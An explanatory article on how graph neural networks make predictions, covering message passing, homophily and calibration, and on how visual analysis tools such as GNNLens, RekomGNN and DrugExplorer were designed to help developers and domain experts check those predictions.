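# Visual analysis tools for checking graph neural network outputs

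## What a graph neural network predicts and who checks it

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions about things and the links between them. It can predict, for example, the topic of a paper in a web of citations, a disease that an existing drug might treat, or the smell of a molecule. To predict something about one item, it combines information from the items connected to it. This often helps, but it also produces mistakes that are hard to trace, because the cause of a wrong answer can lie in a neighbour, or a neighbour's neighbour, rather than the item itself. Visual analysis tools for GNNs are interactive programs that display the model's predictions beside the graph, the data on each item and the model's internal numbers, so that people can look for these causes and decide whether to believe the output.

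### From a graph to a prediction

A graph consists of nodes and the links (or edges) between them. In Cora, a small citation graph that researchers have long used as a test case, the 2,708 nodes are scientific papers and the 5,429 links are citations. Every node has features, which are numbers describing the node itself, and a label, which is the answer the model should give. Each Cora paper has 1,433 features, which record the words it contains, and its label is one of seven topics. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) gave their model all of Cora's features and links but only 20 labels per topic, and tested it on papers whose labels they had held back.

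In a knowledge graph, the nodes and links have types, so a link can record that a drug treats a disease or targets a protein. *A Survey of Graph Neural Networks for Drug Discovery* (2025) describes a 2022 model called GDRnet, which uses a knowledge graph that connects drugs, diseases, genes and parts of the body.

A GNN starts from the features and rewrites them in rounds, called layers. In each layer every node gathers the current numbers of its neighbours, combines them (by adding or averaging, say), and puts the result through a learned function that yields the node's new numbers. This is message passing. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models fit one general form:

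$$h_v^{t+1} = U_t\Big(h_v^t,\ \sum_{u \in N(v)} M_t(h_v^t, h_u^t, e_{uv})\Big)$$

Here $h_v^t$ is the list of numbers that node $v$ holds after $t$ layers, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $e_{uv}$ stands for any features of the link between $v$ and its neighbour $u$. The message function $M_t$ computes what each neighbour contributes, and the update function $U_t$ merges the sum of those contributions with what $v$ already holds. A node's final list is its embedding, which the model uses to make its prediction. Each layer carries information one link further, so after three layers a node's numbers reflect nodes three steps away (Sanchez-Lengeling, Reif and colleagues, 2021, *A Gentle Introduction to Graph Neural Networks*).

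The graph convolutional network (GCN) that Kipf and Welling introduced is about the simplest case. A neighbour's message is just its own numbers times a fixed weight, and the update is one learned matrix $W^t$ followed by ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero:

$$h_v^{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(W^t \sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{h_u^t}{\sqrt{d_v d_u}}\Big)$$

The sum includes $v$ itself, because Kipf and Welling link every node to itself, and $d_v$ is the number of $v$'s links with that extra one counted. Notice that the weights depend only on how many links the nodes have. A citation to an unrelated paper counts exactly as much as a citation to a close relative with the same number of links. (Some later architectures, such as graph attention networks, learn a separate weight for each neighbour.)

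A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a paper's own words give it a score of 0.8 for its true topic, while its three neighbours score 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 for that topic. If all four papers have three links each, every weight in the formula is $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 4} = 1/4$, and the sum is a plain average:

$$\frac{0.8 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1}{4} = 0.3$$

If we ignore the learned matrix, a model that assigns the topic at 0.5 or above now gets this paper wrong because of the paper's neighbours. It would have been right using only the paper's own words.

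Averaging is useful because neighbours usually resemble each other. The share of links that join nodes with the same label is the graph's homophily, $h$. Bahi (2026) proves in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* that, for a simplified model with two equally common classes, averaging over the neighbours multiplies the signal that separates the classes by $2h - 1$, while the variance of the noise shrinks in proportion to the number of neighbours. At $h = 0.9$, averaging is worthwhile because it keeps 80% of the signal and removes much of the noise. At $h = 0.5$ it removes all of the signal, and below 0.5 the average favours the wrong class.

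Models trained on real data show the same damage. *On Performance Discrepancies Across Local Homophily Levels in Graph Neural Networks* (Loveland, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared GNNs with a plain neural network that uses each node's features and ignores the links. On two graphs with high homophily, the GNNs' advantage in F1 score (which penalizes both missed and false assignments) fell by nearly 0.6 for nodes whose neighbourhoods were unlike the rest of the graph, and the plain network did better on those nodes.

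### Outputs and confidence scores

Most GNNs perform one of three tasks. In node classification, the model gives each node a score for every possible class. The scores add up to 1, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. In link prediction, the model takes the embeddings of two nodes and returns the probability that a link should connect them. This can be used to find new uses for existing drugs. *RekomGNN* (Brumar, Appleby and colleagues, 2023) uses a model that recommends datasets and workbooks to business analysts from a graph of 211,515 nodes, which contains about 22 billion possible pairs. In graph classification, the model returns one answer for a whole graph, such as whether a molecule binds to a receptor. This requires a readout function, which merges the embeddings of all the nodes and gives the same result whatever order they come in. The same kind of model can also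 predict a quantity instead of a class. Gilmer and colleagues predicted 13 physical properties of small organic molecules, and for 11 of them the error was within the range chemists consider accurate enough.

People tend to read the highest class score as the model's confidence, and whether they should depends on calibration. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?*, give the standard definition. With $\hat{y}_i$ for the predicted class of node $i$, $y_i$ for the true one and $\hat{c}_i$ for the confidence, a model is perfectly calibrated if

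$$P(y_i = \hat{y}_i \mid \hat{c}_i = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c \in [0,1].$$

Of all the predictions with confidence 0.8, 80% should be correct. No single prediction can confirm or refute this. To measure how far a model falls short, researchers sort its predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. If a bin holds 100 predictions with an average confidence of 0.7 and 85 of them are right, its gap is 0.15 and the model is under-confident there.

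Hsu and colleagues trained GCNs on seven graphs and found that they were generally under-confident, except on one graph of physics co-authors. The image classifier they trained for comparison was over-confident. The GCNs' confidence was more trustworthy for nodes close to the ones used in training, and for nodes whose neighbours had the same predicted label, so a prediction with a score of 0.8 can have a different chance of being correct in different parts of one graph.

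The same confidence score can also correspond to a different accuracy when the graph changes. Bahi found that a single correction factor restored calibration on five real graphs after such a shift, but the correction required the model's true accuracy on the new graph, which can't be measured without new labels. The methods for estimating that accuracy without labels were unreliable on those graphs.

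Even a well-calibrated confidence score would not explain a prediction. If the paper in the example above could belong to only two topics, the model would give the wrong one a confidence of 0.7, but that number would not show that three neighbours produced it. A link score of 0.9 between a drug and a disease also doesn't mean that the drug has a 90% chance of working. The model learned from recorded links, so at best the score estimates how likely the link is to belong in a graph like the recorded one.

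### What one accuracy figure leaves out

Developers usually summarize a model by its accuracy, the share of test cases it gets right. Two models can have the same accuracy but differ in where they fail. If both score 74%, one might be right 74% of the time on every sort of paper, while the other is right 86% of the time on four fifths of the papers and 26% of the time on the remaining fifth. The second model would be nearly useless to anyone whose papers are in that fifth.

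*Disentangling Homophily and Rarity* (Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) examines nodes that share a label with fewer than a quarter of their neighbours. These make up 17.9% of ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph of about 169,000 papers. A graph convolutional network (GCN) was 52 percentage points less accurate on them than on the whole test set, while a network that ignores the links was 27 points less accurate. On the medical citation graph PubMed, the gaps were 37 points for the GCN and 21 for the network that ignores links. Some of these papers are therefore hard to classify from their words alone, and the GCN's accuracy drops even further on them.

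Finding the weak group does not show why the model fails on it. Ness and colleagues tested whether message passing had destroyed the information these nodes need, as the averaging example might suggest. They froze the layers that use the graph and retrained only the last part of the model, which turns embeddings into classes, with extra weight on the groups doing badly. For the GCN on ogbn-arxiv, this recovered about 96% of the improvement that retraining the entire model achieved on the weak group. Much of the useful information had therefore survived in the embeddings, and the final step was using it poorly. But even full retraining raised the group's F1 score by only 0.09, against a gap of 0.33, and gains for the weak group often reduced accuracy elsewhere.

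The accuracy figure also depends on which nodes land in the test set. In *Not All Nodes Are Created Equal*, Jami, Altstidl and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed, redrew the test set at random, and found that between 2% and 29% of the variation in accuracy was associated with how often neighbours in the test set shared labels. That share is modest in most cases, but if a developer tests two models on different random splits, a difference in accuracy may come from the splits rather than the models. The researchers proposed using test sets with matching mixtures of neighbourhoods, which gave steadier results than random splitting on most of 15 datasets.

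All of these analyses need the true labels of a node and its neighbours. A developer working with a test graph has these labels, but a scientist looking at a new prediction generally doesn't.

### Why a graph is harder to look at than a picture

When an image classifier mistakes a dog for a wolf, a person can look at the photograph. Marking the pixels that most influenced the prediction also produces a picture. If the marked pixels cover the snow in the background, the person can immediately see that the classifier relied on the background.

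Unlike an image, a graph has no natural appearance. Every pixel away from the border of an image has eight neighbours in fixed positions, whereas a node can have one neighbour or thousands, in no particular order. A table with a row and a column for every node can represent a graph, but reordering the nodes can make the table look quite different without changing the graph, and even four nodes allow 24 orderings. Drawing the graph with dots and lines does not solve this, because a layout algorithm chooses where each dot goes. The GNN normally does not use those positions, and two dots may be side by side with no link between them. Weather and ocean models are an exception, because their nodes have real locations, and a tool such as *GNN-VIEW* (2026) can place them on a map.

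Features and links also affect predictions together, which *GNNLens* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) identifies as a central difficulty in diagnosing errors. A wrong topic may come from a paper's unusual vocabulary, its neighbours' vocabulary, a misleading citation, or some mixture of these, so a display of the links alone or the features alone can miss the cause. Size is another difficulty. If every paper has ten neighbours, a two-layer model's prediction for one paper can draw on 100 others, each with 1,433 word features in a graph like Cora. Some graphs have millions of nodes, too many to draw legibly at once.

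### Encodings, linked views and projections

All of these tools use visual encoding, the rules that turn data into position, colour, size or shape. In *InteractiveGNNExplainer* (2025), colour shows a node's predicted class, a larger size marks the selected node, and thick green lines mark links that an explanation method (an algorithm that scores contributions to a prediction) rates as important. A single drawing can encode only a few properties this way. Colour can show the predicted class or the true class, but hardly both along with confidence and a thousand features.

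Tools therefore split the data over several linked views, so that selecting items in one view highlights or filters the same items in the others. This selecting is called brushing, and often means dragging a rectangle or a freehand lasso around a group of points. In the example of the misclassified paper, a developer brushes a cluster of errors in one view, and the graph view highlights the same papers, including this one, which has three neighbours in the colour of another topic. The feature view shows that the paper contains words typical of its true topic. The developer has to combine these views to suspect that the neighbours caused the error, and then has to test that suspicion.

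People can't compare embeddings by reading lists of several hundred numbers, so a projection turns each list into a point on a flat picture. The popular methods t-SNE and UMAP are designed to place nodes with similar embeddings close together, while the older principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Kipf and Welling published a t-SNE plot of Cora embeddings from inside their model, coloured by topic. Hohman, Kahng and colleagues' *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (2018), a survey of visualization for neural networks in general, includes such scatter plots among the standard techniques.

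Flattening 512 numbers per node onto a page distorts some of the distances between nodes. At most three points on a flat page can all be equally far from one another, but with 512 numbers per node, 513 points can be. Any flat picture of those 513 points has to put some closer together than others, and the reader can't tell from the picture which distances are real. An odd cluster or a stray point is therefore a good reason to look at the original numbers, but weak evidence by itself.

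### Developers and domain experts

Hohman and colleagues divide the audience for such displays into people who build models, people who use them and non-experts. *GNN 101*, by Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024), is a tool for learners that runs in a web browser and connects the terms of formulas like those above to animated calculations on real graphs. Model builders and model users do most of the checking of predictions, and the two groups have different needs.

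Model developers want to know where the model fails and what to change. Jin and colleagues worked for four months with two GNN specialists, both co-authors of the paper. The specialists asked for an overview of the results, then a way to find errors that have something in common, then enough detail to work out the cause. One of them wanted to check a hunch that misclassified nodes tend to lie many links away from any labelled node. A developer can respond to such a finding by labelling more nodes, cleaning the data or changing the architecture.

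A domain expert, such as a pharmacologist or a forecaster, knows the subject but may know little about neural networks. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) counts such people among its "data experts", who use visual tools to inspect a model's uncertainty and failures without knowing the algorithm in detail. They usually examine one prediction at a time. For example, GDRnet predicted several existing drugs as possible COVID-19 treatments, including ivermectin, sirolimus and dexamethasone. A pharmacologist deciding which of them merits a trial has no label to check the predictions against, so has to judge whether the connections behind each one make biological sense.

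Brumar and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two invented people, Maya (an engineer who builds a recommender) and Eduardo (the analyst who will receive its recommendations). They think one tool could serve both, but not as well as separate tools would, and they designed theirs, RekomGNN, for Maya. Most designers have made the same choice. *Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2024) argues that technical needs have shaped explanations of GNN predictions more than end users' needs have. It found only two papers on helping people understand such explanations, one about DrugExplorer, a tool for drug researchers, and the other about RekomGNN.

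## Turning an expert's question into a visual tool

An engineer looking for a fault in a recommender and a pharmacologist choosing a drug to test may both start from a link score, but they need different information displayed beside it. Working out what each of them needs is hard because most people can't accurately describe how they analyse data. Visualization researchers usually do it through a design study. *Design Study Methodology* (Sedlmair, Meyer and Munzner, 2012) defines this as a project in which researchers analyse a real problem that domain experts face, design a visual tool for it, check whether the tool helps, and use what they learned to improve the guidelines for later designers. A design study must involve real users and real data. RekomGNN and DrugExplorer came out of design studies, and Jin and colleagues developed GNNLens in a similar way.

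### The nine stages of a design study

Drawing on 21 of their own design studies, three of which they consider failures, Sedlmair, Meyer and Munzner divide a design study into nine stages. Before a project starts, researchers *learn* the visualization literature, *winnow* the possible collaborations and *cast* people in roles. They then *discover* the experts' problem, *design* a solution, *implement* it and *deploy* it. Afterwards they *reflect* on the result and *write* it up. The stages overlap, and teams constantly return to earlier ones. Jumping ahead does more harm than going back, and typically means writing software before talking to the people who will use it. It is the first of the 32 pitfalls the researchers list.

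Casting collaborators in the right roles needs particular care with GNN tools, because the most readily available collaborators are often machine-learning researchers. The framework distinguishes the front-line analyst, who will use the tool on real data, from the gatekeeper, who can approve or block the project. It also contains a warning about fellow tool builders, who want to add a visual display to something they have made and may never have met a front-line analyst. One of the three failures, a project called WikeVis, began with a tool builder who promised to introduce the researchers to analysts who had data. The gatekeeper then told the researchers that no data existed yet and that they could not meet the analysts until they had a tool to show. They built a prototype from the tool builder's vague description and synthetic data, and gave up after months of work.

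During discovery, interviews are not enough. Silent observation also worked badly when the researchers tried it, because much of data analysis happens in the analyst's head. Sitting with people at work and interrupting them with questions worked better. Experts also like to propose visualizations, and the researchers often had to steer them back to describing the problem.

At the design stage, the team should consider many alternatives and show the experts a few of them, perhaps as paper mock-ups. A researcher with a favourite technique is liable to skip this step and conclude that the experts need that technique. Deployment should last at least several weeks. Experts who have worked closely with a team tend to speak well of its tool, so Sedlmair and colleagues treat praise as necessary but far from sufficient evidence that the tool works.

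If a task is precisely defined and all the information it requires is already in the computer, an algorithm can probably do it, and no design study is needed. An algorithm can count a classifier's errors on a labelled test set, for example, but much of the knowledge needed to decide whether a predicted drug makes biological sense is in the pharmacologist's head.

### Four levels, each with its own way to go wrong

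The stages set out what a team should do and roughly when. *A Nested Model for Visualization Design and Validation* (Munzner, 2009) sorts the design decisions into four levels. At the domain level, designers describe the users' problem and data in the users' own vocabulary. At the abstraction level, they restate that problem as general operations (compare, filter, find anomalies) on general types of data, such as a table or a graph. At the third level they choose the visual encoding and interaction, and at the fourth they choose the algorithms that produce the display.

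Suppose a team is building a tool for the pharmacologist. It could make a mistake at any of the four levels:

1. **Domain.** The team assumes that pharmacologists want to know how the network computes a score, when they actually want to choose which drugs to test. This is the wrong problem.
2. **Abstraction.** The team understands the problem but restates it as "rank the drug's neighbours by importance", when the users need to follow a connection from the drug to the disease. The tool displays the wrong thing.
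3. **Encoding and interaction.** The tool contains the right connections, but draws them as a tangle of crossing lines that nobody can follow.
4. **Algorithm.** The drawing is clear but takes ten minutes per drug, so nobody compares forty drugs.

The levels are nested. Each takes its input from the one above, so an early error undermines every level below it. Munzner's example is a generation of tools for people who felt lost while browsing the web. The designers assumed that a picture of how pages link to each other would help people find a page. People don't need that structure to find a page, so even a well-drawn picture only gave them more to think about.

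Abstraction is often the hardest level to get right, and graphs add a particular difficulty because one can swap the nodes and the links. Sedlmair and colleagues describe a tool for genome assembly, where the software stored strands of sequence as nodes and their overlaps as links. The biologists often sketched the reverse, and a display that matched their sketches helped them reason about the software's output. Experts reacted with "shock and horror" when the researchers proposed a similar swap in one of their own projects.

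Each kind of error also needs its own test. A laboratory experiment can show that people trace connections faster in one drawing than in another. This is evidence about the encoding, but it doesn't show whether tracing connections helps anyone choose a drug. To find out, the team has to watch target users do their own work with the tool, preferably over a long period. Even then, a bad result is ambiguous, because a poor drawing can make a sound abstraction look useless.

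### Adding explanations to the model

Munzner's levels don't include a method for finding the right answer at each one. Marai (2017) objects that existing design models lack a clear method for the domain step, and proposes a framework that focuses on users' activities and tasks. While building DrugExplorer, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) found that the existing models also had little guidance on how to find out what sort of explanation users needed. They describe this problem in *Extending the Nested Model for User-Centric XAI* (XAI is explainable AI, the field that develops ways to show why a model gave a particular output). Designers of earlier tools had usually taken an explanation method that was popular in machine learning and then worked out how to draw its results.

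Wang and colleagues therefore gathered the design considerations from nine XAI frameworks, merged similar ones, dropped those irrelevant to domain users, and sorted the rest into the four levels. They organized them as blocks, which are the separate choices or findings at each level. Meyer, Sedlmair, Quinan and Munzner introduced blocks when they refined the nested model, along with guidelines that describe how one block relates to another.

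The domain level has four blocks:

- **Target user:** the users' field, their knowledge of AI and their role. DrugExplorer's users are biologists, physicians and pharmacologists.
- **Usage context:** when and where people will use the explanation, including how much time they have and how much depends on the decision. Here the moment comes after the model has produced a list of candidate drugs and before anyone spends money on laboratory tests.
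- **XAI goal:** what the users want to achieve with the explanation, which may differ from the purpose of the model. The model's purpose is to find candidate drugs. The explanation should help an expert judge whether one candidate deserves further study (goal G1) and pick the most promising few from a long list (G2).
- **Domain explanation:** how an expert in the field would explain the same thing to a colleague. Wang and colleagues think earlier work often overlooked this block, and it did the most to shape their tool.

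The first of the abstraction level's three blocks is the *format* of the explanation. XAI frameworks commonly distinguish explanations by attribution (which features mattered), by example (similar cases) and by rule, but these categories overlap on a graph. If a model assigns a node to type A because it is connected to several nodes of type A, those neighbours are both similar examples and the parts of the input that mattered. Wang and colleagues reviewed methods for explaining GNNs and settled on three other formats: important nodes, paths that connect the items in question, and subgraphs, which are pieces of the input graph.

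*Granularity* is how much an explanation covers. A local explanation covers one prediction, and a global one covers the whole model. Wang's collaborators asked for something in between, because they tend to think about drugs in groups that act on the body in a similar way. A group explanation covers several similar predictions.

The last block, *operation*, is what the user does with the explanation. There are five main operations, which are easiest to understand as questions about a predicted drug:

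- *Why* did the model link this drug to this disease?
- *Why not* some other drug?
- *What if* the input were slightly different?
- *How to* change the input so that the model gives a different answer?
- *What else* is similar to this drug and has a similar prediction?

The encoding level covers how to draw the chosen format at the chosen granularity and how to support the operations. The extension differs most clearly from Munzner's original at the algorithm level, where the main danger in the original is slow code. An algorithm that explains predictions can be fast and still pick out connections that the model hardly used, so Wang and colleagues ask designers to weigh its stability and faithfulness as well as its speed. Faithfulness means how closely an explanation reflects what the model used, whether or not it sounds plausible.

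### How one choice limits the next

DrugExplorer began as a prototype for finding drugs against SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. Its initial requirements came from XAI researchers who co-authored the paper, not from users. These researchers also supplied the explanation method, GNNExplainer, which explains a prediction with a subgraph. By accepting this method, the team had also largely settled on subgraphs as the format for explanations.

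For the second version, which covers drug repurposing in general, the team used feedback on the prototype and started from the way experts reason. Asked why ibuprofen relieves pain, a pharmacologist would describe a mechanism. The drug inhibits COX, which the body needs to make prostaglandins through a process called the arachidonic acid pathway, and prostaglandins help to cause pain. In a knowledge graph, this argument looks like a path:

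ibuprofen → COX → arachidonic acid pathway → pain

The tool therefore presents its explanations as paths. A subgraph might contain the same path, but the user would have to find it among everything else, and a list of important neighbours leaves out the connection.

The path format also determined how explanations could be grouped. Every node in the path has a type, so the path is one instance of a meta-path, the sequence of types drug, protein, pathway, disease. A single meta-path can summarize many paths for many drugs. Lists of nodes and subgraphs could not be grouped as effectively.

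The two goals determined which operations the tool had to support. To judge one drug (G1), users need to know *why* it was predicted, and because a single drug can have many explanatory paths, they also need to summarize the paths and filter out unconvincing ones. To choose among many drugs (G2), they need to know *what else* was predicted, which means grouping similar drugs and comparing the groups. To support these operations, the team designed MetaMatrix, a matrix with a column for each drug and a row for each meta-path. The prototype had started from an explanation method, but for the second version the team chose the method after the display design had made its requirements clear. They tried several, including GNNExplainer, and chose GraphMask for its high fidelity. They then adapted it to keep only the few links that contribute most to a prediction.

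This reasoning is persuasive, and a later test with 12 medical professionals supported the choice of paths over nodes. But the team's reason for ranking nodes last is awkward. Node-based explanations mainly show how messages pass through the GNN's layers, which is nothing like how a biologist thinks but is how the model works. A format that resembles expert reasoning is easier to read, but it may also make the model appear to reason like an expert. A pharmacologist could find a path convincing because it describes a real mechanism, even if the model gave it little weight. Only the requirement of faithfulness at the algorithm level protects against this, and it comes in after the team has chosen the format.

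Leaving out *what if* also seems hasty. Wang and colleagues took it to mean changing the structure of a compound, which is part of discovering new drugs. But a user could also check the explanation directly by deleting the link between ibuprofen and COX and seeing whether the score falls.

### The tasks of three tools

Designers of other GNN tools answered similar questions for different users. The table compares their task abstractions, which are the general operations they derived from what their users wanted to know. R1 to R3 are the requirements for GNNLens, T1 to T4 are the tasks for RekomGNN, and G1 and G2 are the goals for DrugExplorer.

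| Tool and user | Question | Model output | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNLens: GNN developer | How did the model do overall, and what might its errors be related to? | Predicted classes for all nodes | R1: get an overview of the results |
| GNNLens: GNN developer | What do the wrong predictions have in common? | A set of misclassified nodes | R2: identify error patterns |
| GNNLens: GNN developer | What caused these errors? | Misclassified nodes, with their features and neighbours | R3: analyse the cause |
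| RekomGNN: machine-learning or software engineer | What does the model recommend for this user or dataset? | Link probabilities for one chosen node | T1: summarize |
| RekomGNN: machine-learning or software engineer | How do these recommendations differ? | Probabilities of several recommended items | T2: compare |
| RekomGNN: machine-learning or software engineer | What kinds of items are these, and how alike are they? | Probabilities by item type, with item features | T3: contextualize |
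| RekomGNN: machine-learning or software engineer | Is this a good recommendation? | One recommended item and its probability | T4: validate, using own knowledge |
| DrugExplorer: drug expert | Does this drug deserve further study? | One predicted drug–disease link | G1: ask *why*; summarize and filter paths |
| DrugExplorer: drug expert | Which of these drugs are the most promising? | A ranked list of drugs | G2: ask *what else*; group and compare drugs |

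GNNLens users work with labelled data, so they know which predictions are wrong and can start from all the errors. The two specialists behind its requirements suspected two main causes of error, noise in the training data (such as identical nodes with different labels) and a model that combined information from neighbours badly. A developer has to inspect both features and links to tell these causes apart, so GNNLens includes a view of the graph.

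Brumar and colleagues had no correct answers to start from, so "validate" means that an engineer accepts or rejects a recommendation based on what they know. Their collaborators usually had questions about particular nodes, so RekomGNN begins with one node and its recommendations. The tool doesn't draw the input graph because the researchers found no evidence that a drawing helped their collaborators judge recommendations. An engineer using a drawing would have to count the steps between two items to find how far apart they were, whereas the tool can calculate and display that number. The graph's size was another reason to leave it out. Omitting the graph is reasonable given RekomGNN's tasks, but it would be a mistake in GNNLens, where R3 depends on it.

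RekomGNN's engineers are its real users, so in that sense the researchers gave them the right role. But they arguably resemble the fellow tool builders in the WikeVis story, because when they rate a recommendation, they are guessing what an analyst would find useful. The analyst only sees the recommendations later.

### A broader list of requirements

*Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2024) proposes requirements for GNN explanations in any domain. A system should present explanations that people can understand and evaluate, let them interact with the explanations, and let them contribute input that improves the model, the explanation method or both. DrugExplorer focused mostly on understanding and interaction. Wang and colleagues hoped the model could eventually learn from the meta-paths that experts hide, but left this to future work. RekomGNN comes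 closer to meeting the input requirement because engineers can rate recommendations and export the ratings for their own development work.

Besides AI experts and domain experts, the paper also includes as users managers who decide whether to fund or adopt a model, and data scientists who act as intermediaries. Designers should consider when in a model's development people will look at the explanations, and whether they will do so together or separately, in one place or remotely. The paper adds *compare in* and *compare out* to the five operations. *Compare in* sets explanations of positive and negative examples from one model side by side, and *compare out* compares the results of different models on the same data. The paper also calls for systems that work on graphs from several domains and on graphs that change over time.

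These are sensible things to consider, but the evidence for them is thin, because the paper derives them from earlier literature and argument rather than from watching people use explanations. Its two prototypes display explanations for a model that predicts economic hardship in Chicago neighbourhoods. One is a flat map that supports only *why*. The other is a virtual-reality graph, which the paper says supports *why*, *why not*, *what if* and *what else*. But users can only rotate and scale the graph and select and explore its nodes, and it is hard to see how they could ask *what if* without being able to change the input. Neither prototype accepts feedback for improving the model, and the researchers had not yet evaluated either one.

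### Can a few collaborators speak for everyone else?

All of these designs depend on what a small number of people told the designers. Requests from two co-authors shaped GNNLens. One develops new kinds of GNN, and the other applies GNNs in areas such as online education. They also tried each version of the tool, and their comments informed the requirements. RekomGNN had nine collaborators (four software engineers, four machine-learning engineers and a project manager), none of whom had used GNNs for recommendation. They helped shape the design and then gave the feedback on the finished tool.

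*Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023) examined 52 papers on visualization tools for machine learning, including the GNNLens paper. About three quarters had consulted experts to identify requirements, but many did not explain how they chose those experts. Only five had involved both machine-learning experts and domain experts. In three papers, the authors themselves were the expert participants, and in several, the same experts helped design and evaluate the tool.

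A team risks building a tool that confirms what its collaborators already believed. A tool designed around one GNNLens specialist's hunch about distant labels is well suited to confirming it, but may be less useful for finding a cause that neither specialist had thought of. Subramonyam and Hullman point out that a successful case study proves only that a tool can help at least once. Only 19 of the 52 papers in the survey described or measured the effect of a change to a model. For GNNLens, the survey mentions only possible future work to improve such models.

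Experts can be wrong about what they need, so recruiting more of them would not solve everything. During the tutorial, one participant in the DrugExplorer study thought the subgraph display was "so much better" than the others. After using all of the displays to assess predictions, they found that paths gave all the necessary information more directly. If the team had relied on first impressions, it might have built a different tool.

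A different team might also have reached a different design from the same starting point. Brumar and colleagues acknowledge this and say other researchers may find a use for the input graph that their study did not reveal. This would be a serious weakness in most sciences, but Sedlmair and colleagues argue that design studies aim for transferability rather than reproducibility. A study succeeds if the team makes something useful and others can apply what it learned. Meyer and Dykes (2019), in *Criteria for Rigor in Visualization Design Study*, go further and write that a design study "is not reproducible, nor should it be". They think a designer's knowledge always depends in part on the people, the data and the designer's own background. Researchers therefore have to describe their situation in enough detail for readers to decide whether their own is similar enough for the lessons to carry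 over. In one of Meyer and Dykes's examples, a team had trouble getting its neuroscientist collaborators to agree, recognized the problem from a design study with energy analysts, and successfully borrowed the workshop method used there.

The reasoning behind DrugExplorer can transfer to other experts, even if Wang's collaborators aren't typical. Paths suited them because they explain drugs by mechanisms, and other experts can choose a visual form by asking how they explain things themselves. A fraud investigator who follows money through a chain of accounts might want paths, while a chemist who judges a molecule by the groups of atoms it contains would probably be better off with subgraphs.

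So the reply is a good answer to the complaint that another team would have built something else, but a much weaker answer to the complaint about two co-authors. Meyer and Dykes say a rigorous design study should be informed, reflexive, abundant, plausible, resonant and transparent. By abundant they mean drawing on many voices, datasets and alternative designs, ideally until further ones yield no new insights. They don't expect any single study to meet all six criteria, but two specialists from the research team fall far short of abundance.

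The reply also doesn't cover claims that a tool improves models or helps people make better decisions. Those are empirical claims, and testing them requires comparing the results with what people would do without the tool. Subramonyam and Hullman found that papers often made such claims in general terms after only a few case studies. They recommend that researchers report the datasets they used, how long people took to learn the tool, what confused them, and how the model performed before and after any changes. They also want researchers to disclose how much they had to search for the examples they published, because an insight found in the first ten minutes is stronger evidence for a tool than one that took its developers a month to find.

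## Finding patterns among wrong predictions

GNNLens starts with every node a model got wrong and helps a developer sort the errors into groups that may share a cause. That cause can lie in the features, the links or both.

### Two models for comparison

To separate the two influences, Jin and colleagues train two more models on the same task. One is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that receives each node's features but no links. The other, which they call GNN Without Using Features (GNNWUF), receives the links but no features. On a citation graph, the MLP classifies a paper by its words, and GNNWUF classifies it by its position among the citations. The developer then compares both models' predictions for each node with those of the original GNN.

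Three predictions can match or differ in five ways. For a node the GNN got wrong, each suggests a different place to look:

| Pattern | What it suggests | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| All three models predict the same wrong class | Features and links both point to that class | Whether the recorded label is correct |
| The GNN matches GNNWUF but not the MLP | The links may have misled the GNN | The neighbours and their labels |
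| The GNN matches the MLP but not GNNWUF | The features may have misled the GNN | The node's features, and training nodes that resemble it |
| The MLP and GNNWUF match, but the GNN differs | The error may come from how the GNN combines the two | Whether the error recurs when the GNN is retrained |
| All three differ | The evidence for any class is probably weak | The confidence score, and whether the node fits several classes |

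The misclassified paper from the averaging example, whose own words scored 0.8 for its true topic, would probably show the second pattern. An MLP would classify it correctly from its words, while the GNN and GNNWUF would both predict its neighbours' topic.

These patterns are easier to interpret if the developer knows each model's overall accuracy. In *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*, Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018) tested such models on many random splits of eight graphs. On Cora, a GCN averaged 81.5% accuracy, an MLP 58.2%, and label propagation (a simple method that spreads known labels along the links and ignores features) 74.4%. On Amazon Photo, a graph of products that Jin's team also used, the GCN averaged 91.2% and the MLP 69.6%. At those accuracies, the two models must disagree on at least a fifth of the products. A disagreement there is unremarkable by itself because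 the MLP is often wrong, but it is more informative when the MLP is right and the GNN is wrong.

### Measuring a node's surroundings

GNNLens also calculates several metrics for each node. The first is neighbour label consistency, the share of a node's neighbours that have the same label as the node:

$$c(v) = \frac{\text{number of neighbours } u \text{ with } y_u = y_v}{\text{number of neighbours of } v}$$

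Consistency is homophily measured at a single node. For example, a paper on neural networks with ten citation links, two of them to other papers on neural networks, has a consistency of 0.2.

The distance to the nearest training node is the number of links on the shortest path to a node whose label was used in training. A developer can use it to test the specialist's hunch that errors tend to lie far from labelled nodes. Messages carry features rather than labels, but distance might still matter because training adjusts the model to give the right answers at the training nodes, and nearby nodes receive many of the same messages. In a two-layer model, each node uses features from nodes up to two links away, so two nodes more than four links apart have no input in common.

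GNNLens also records the labels of the nearest training nodes. A node can be one link from a training node and still be badly placed if that training node belongs to another class. Finally, the tool finds the training nodes with the most similar features, regardless of links, and records their labels. If a node's nearest training nodes have the wrong label but the most similar ones have the right label, its position in the graph is more likely to be the problem than its features.

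### From all the errors to a few nodes

To find what the errors have in common, a developer has to compare the true class, three predicted classes, and the labels of two sets of training nodes. GNNLens first shows these in a Parallel Sets view. *Parallel Sets* (Bendix, Kosara and Hauser, 2005) introduced this display for categorical data and demonstrated it on 93,872 customer records. Each variable has an axis divided into one box per category. Bands connect the boxes on neighbouring axes, and a band's width shows how many records belong to both categories.

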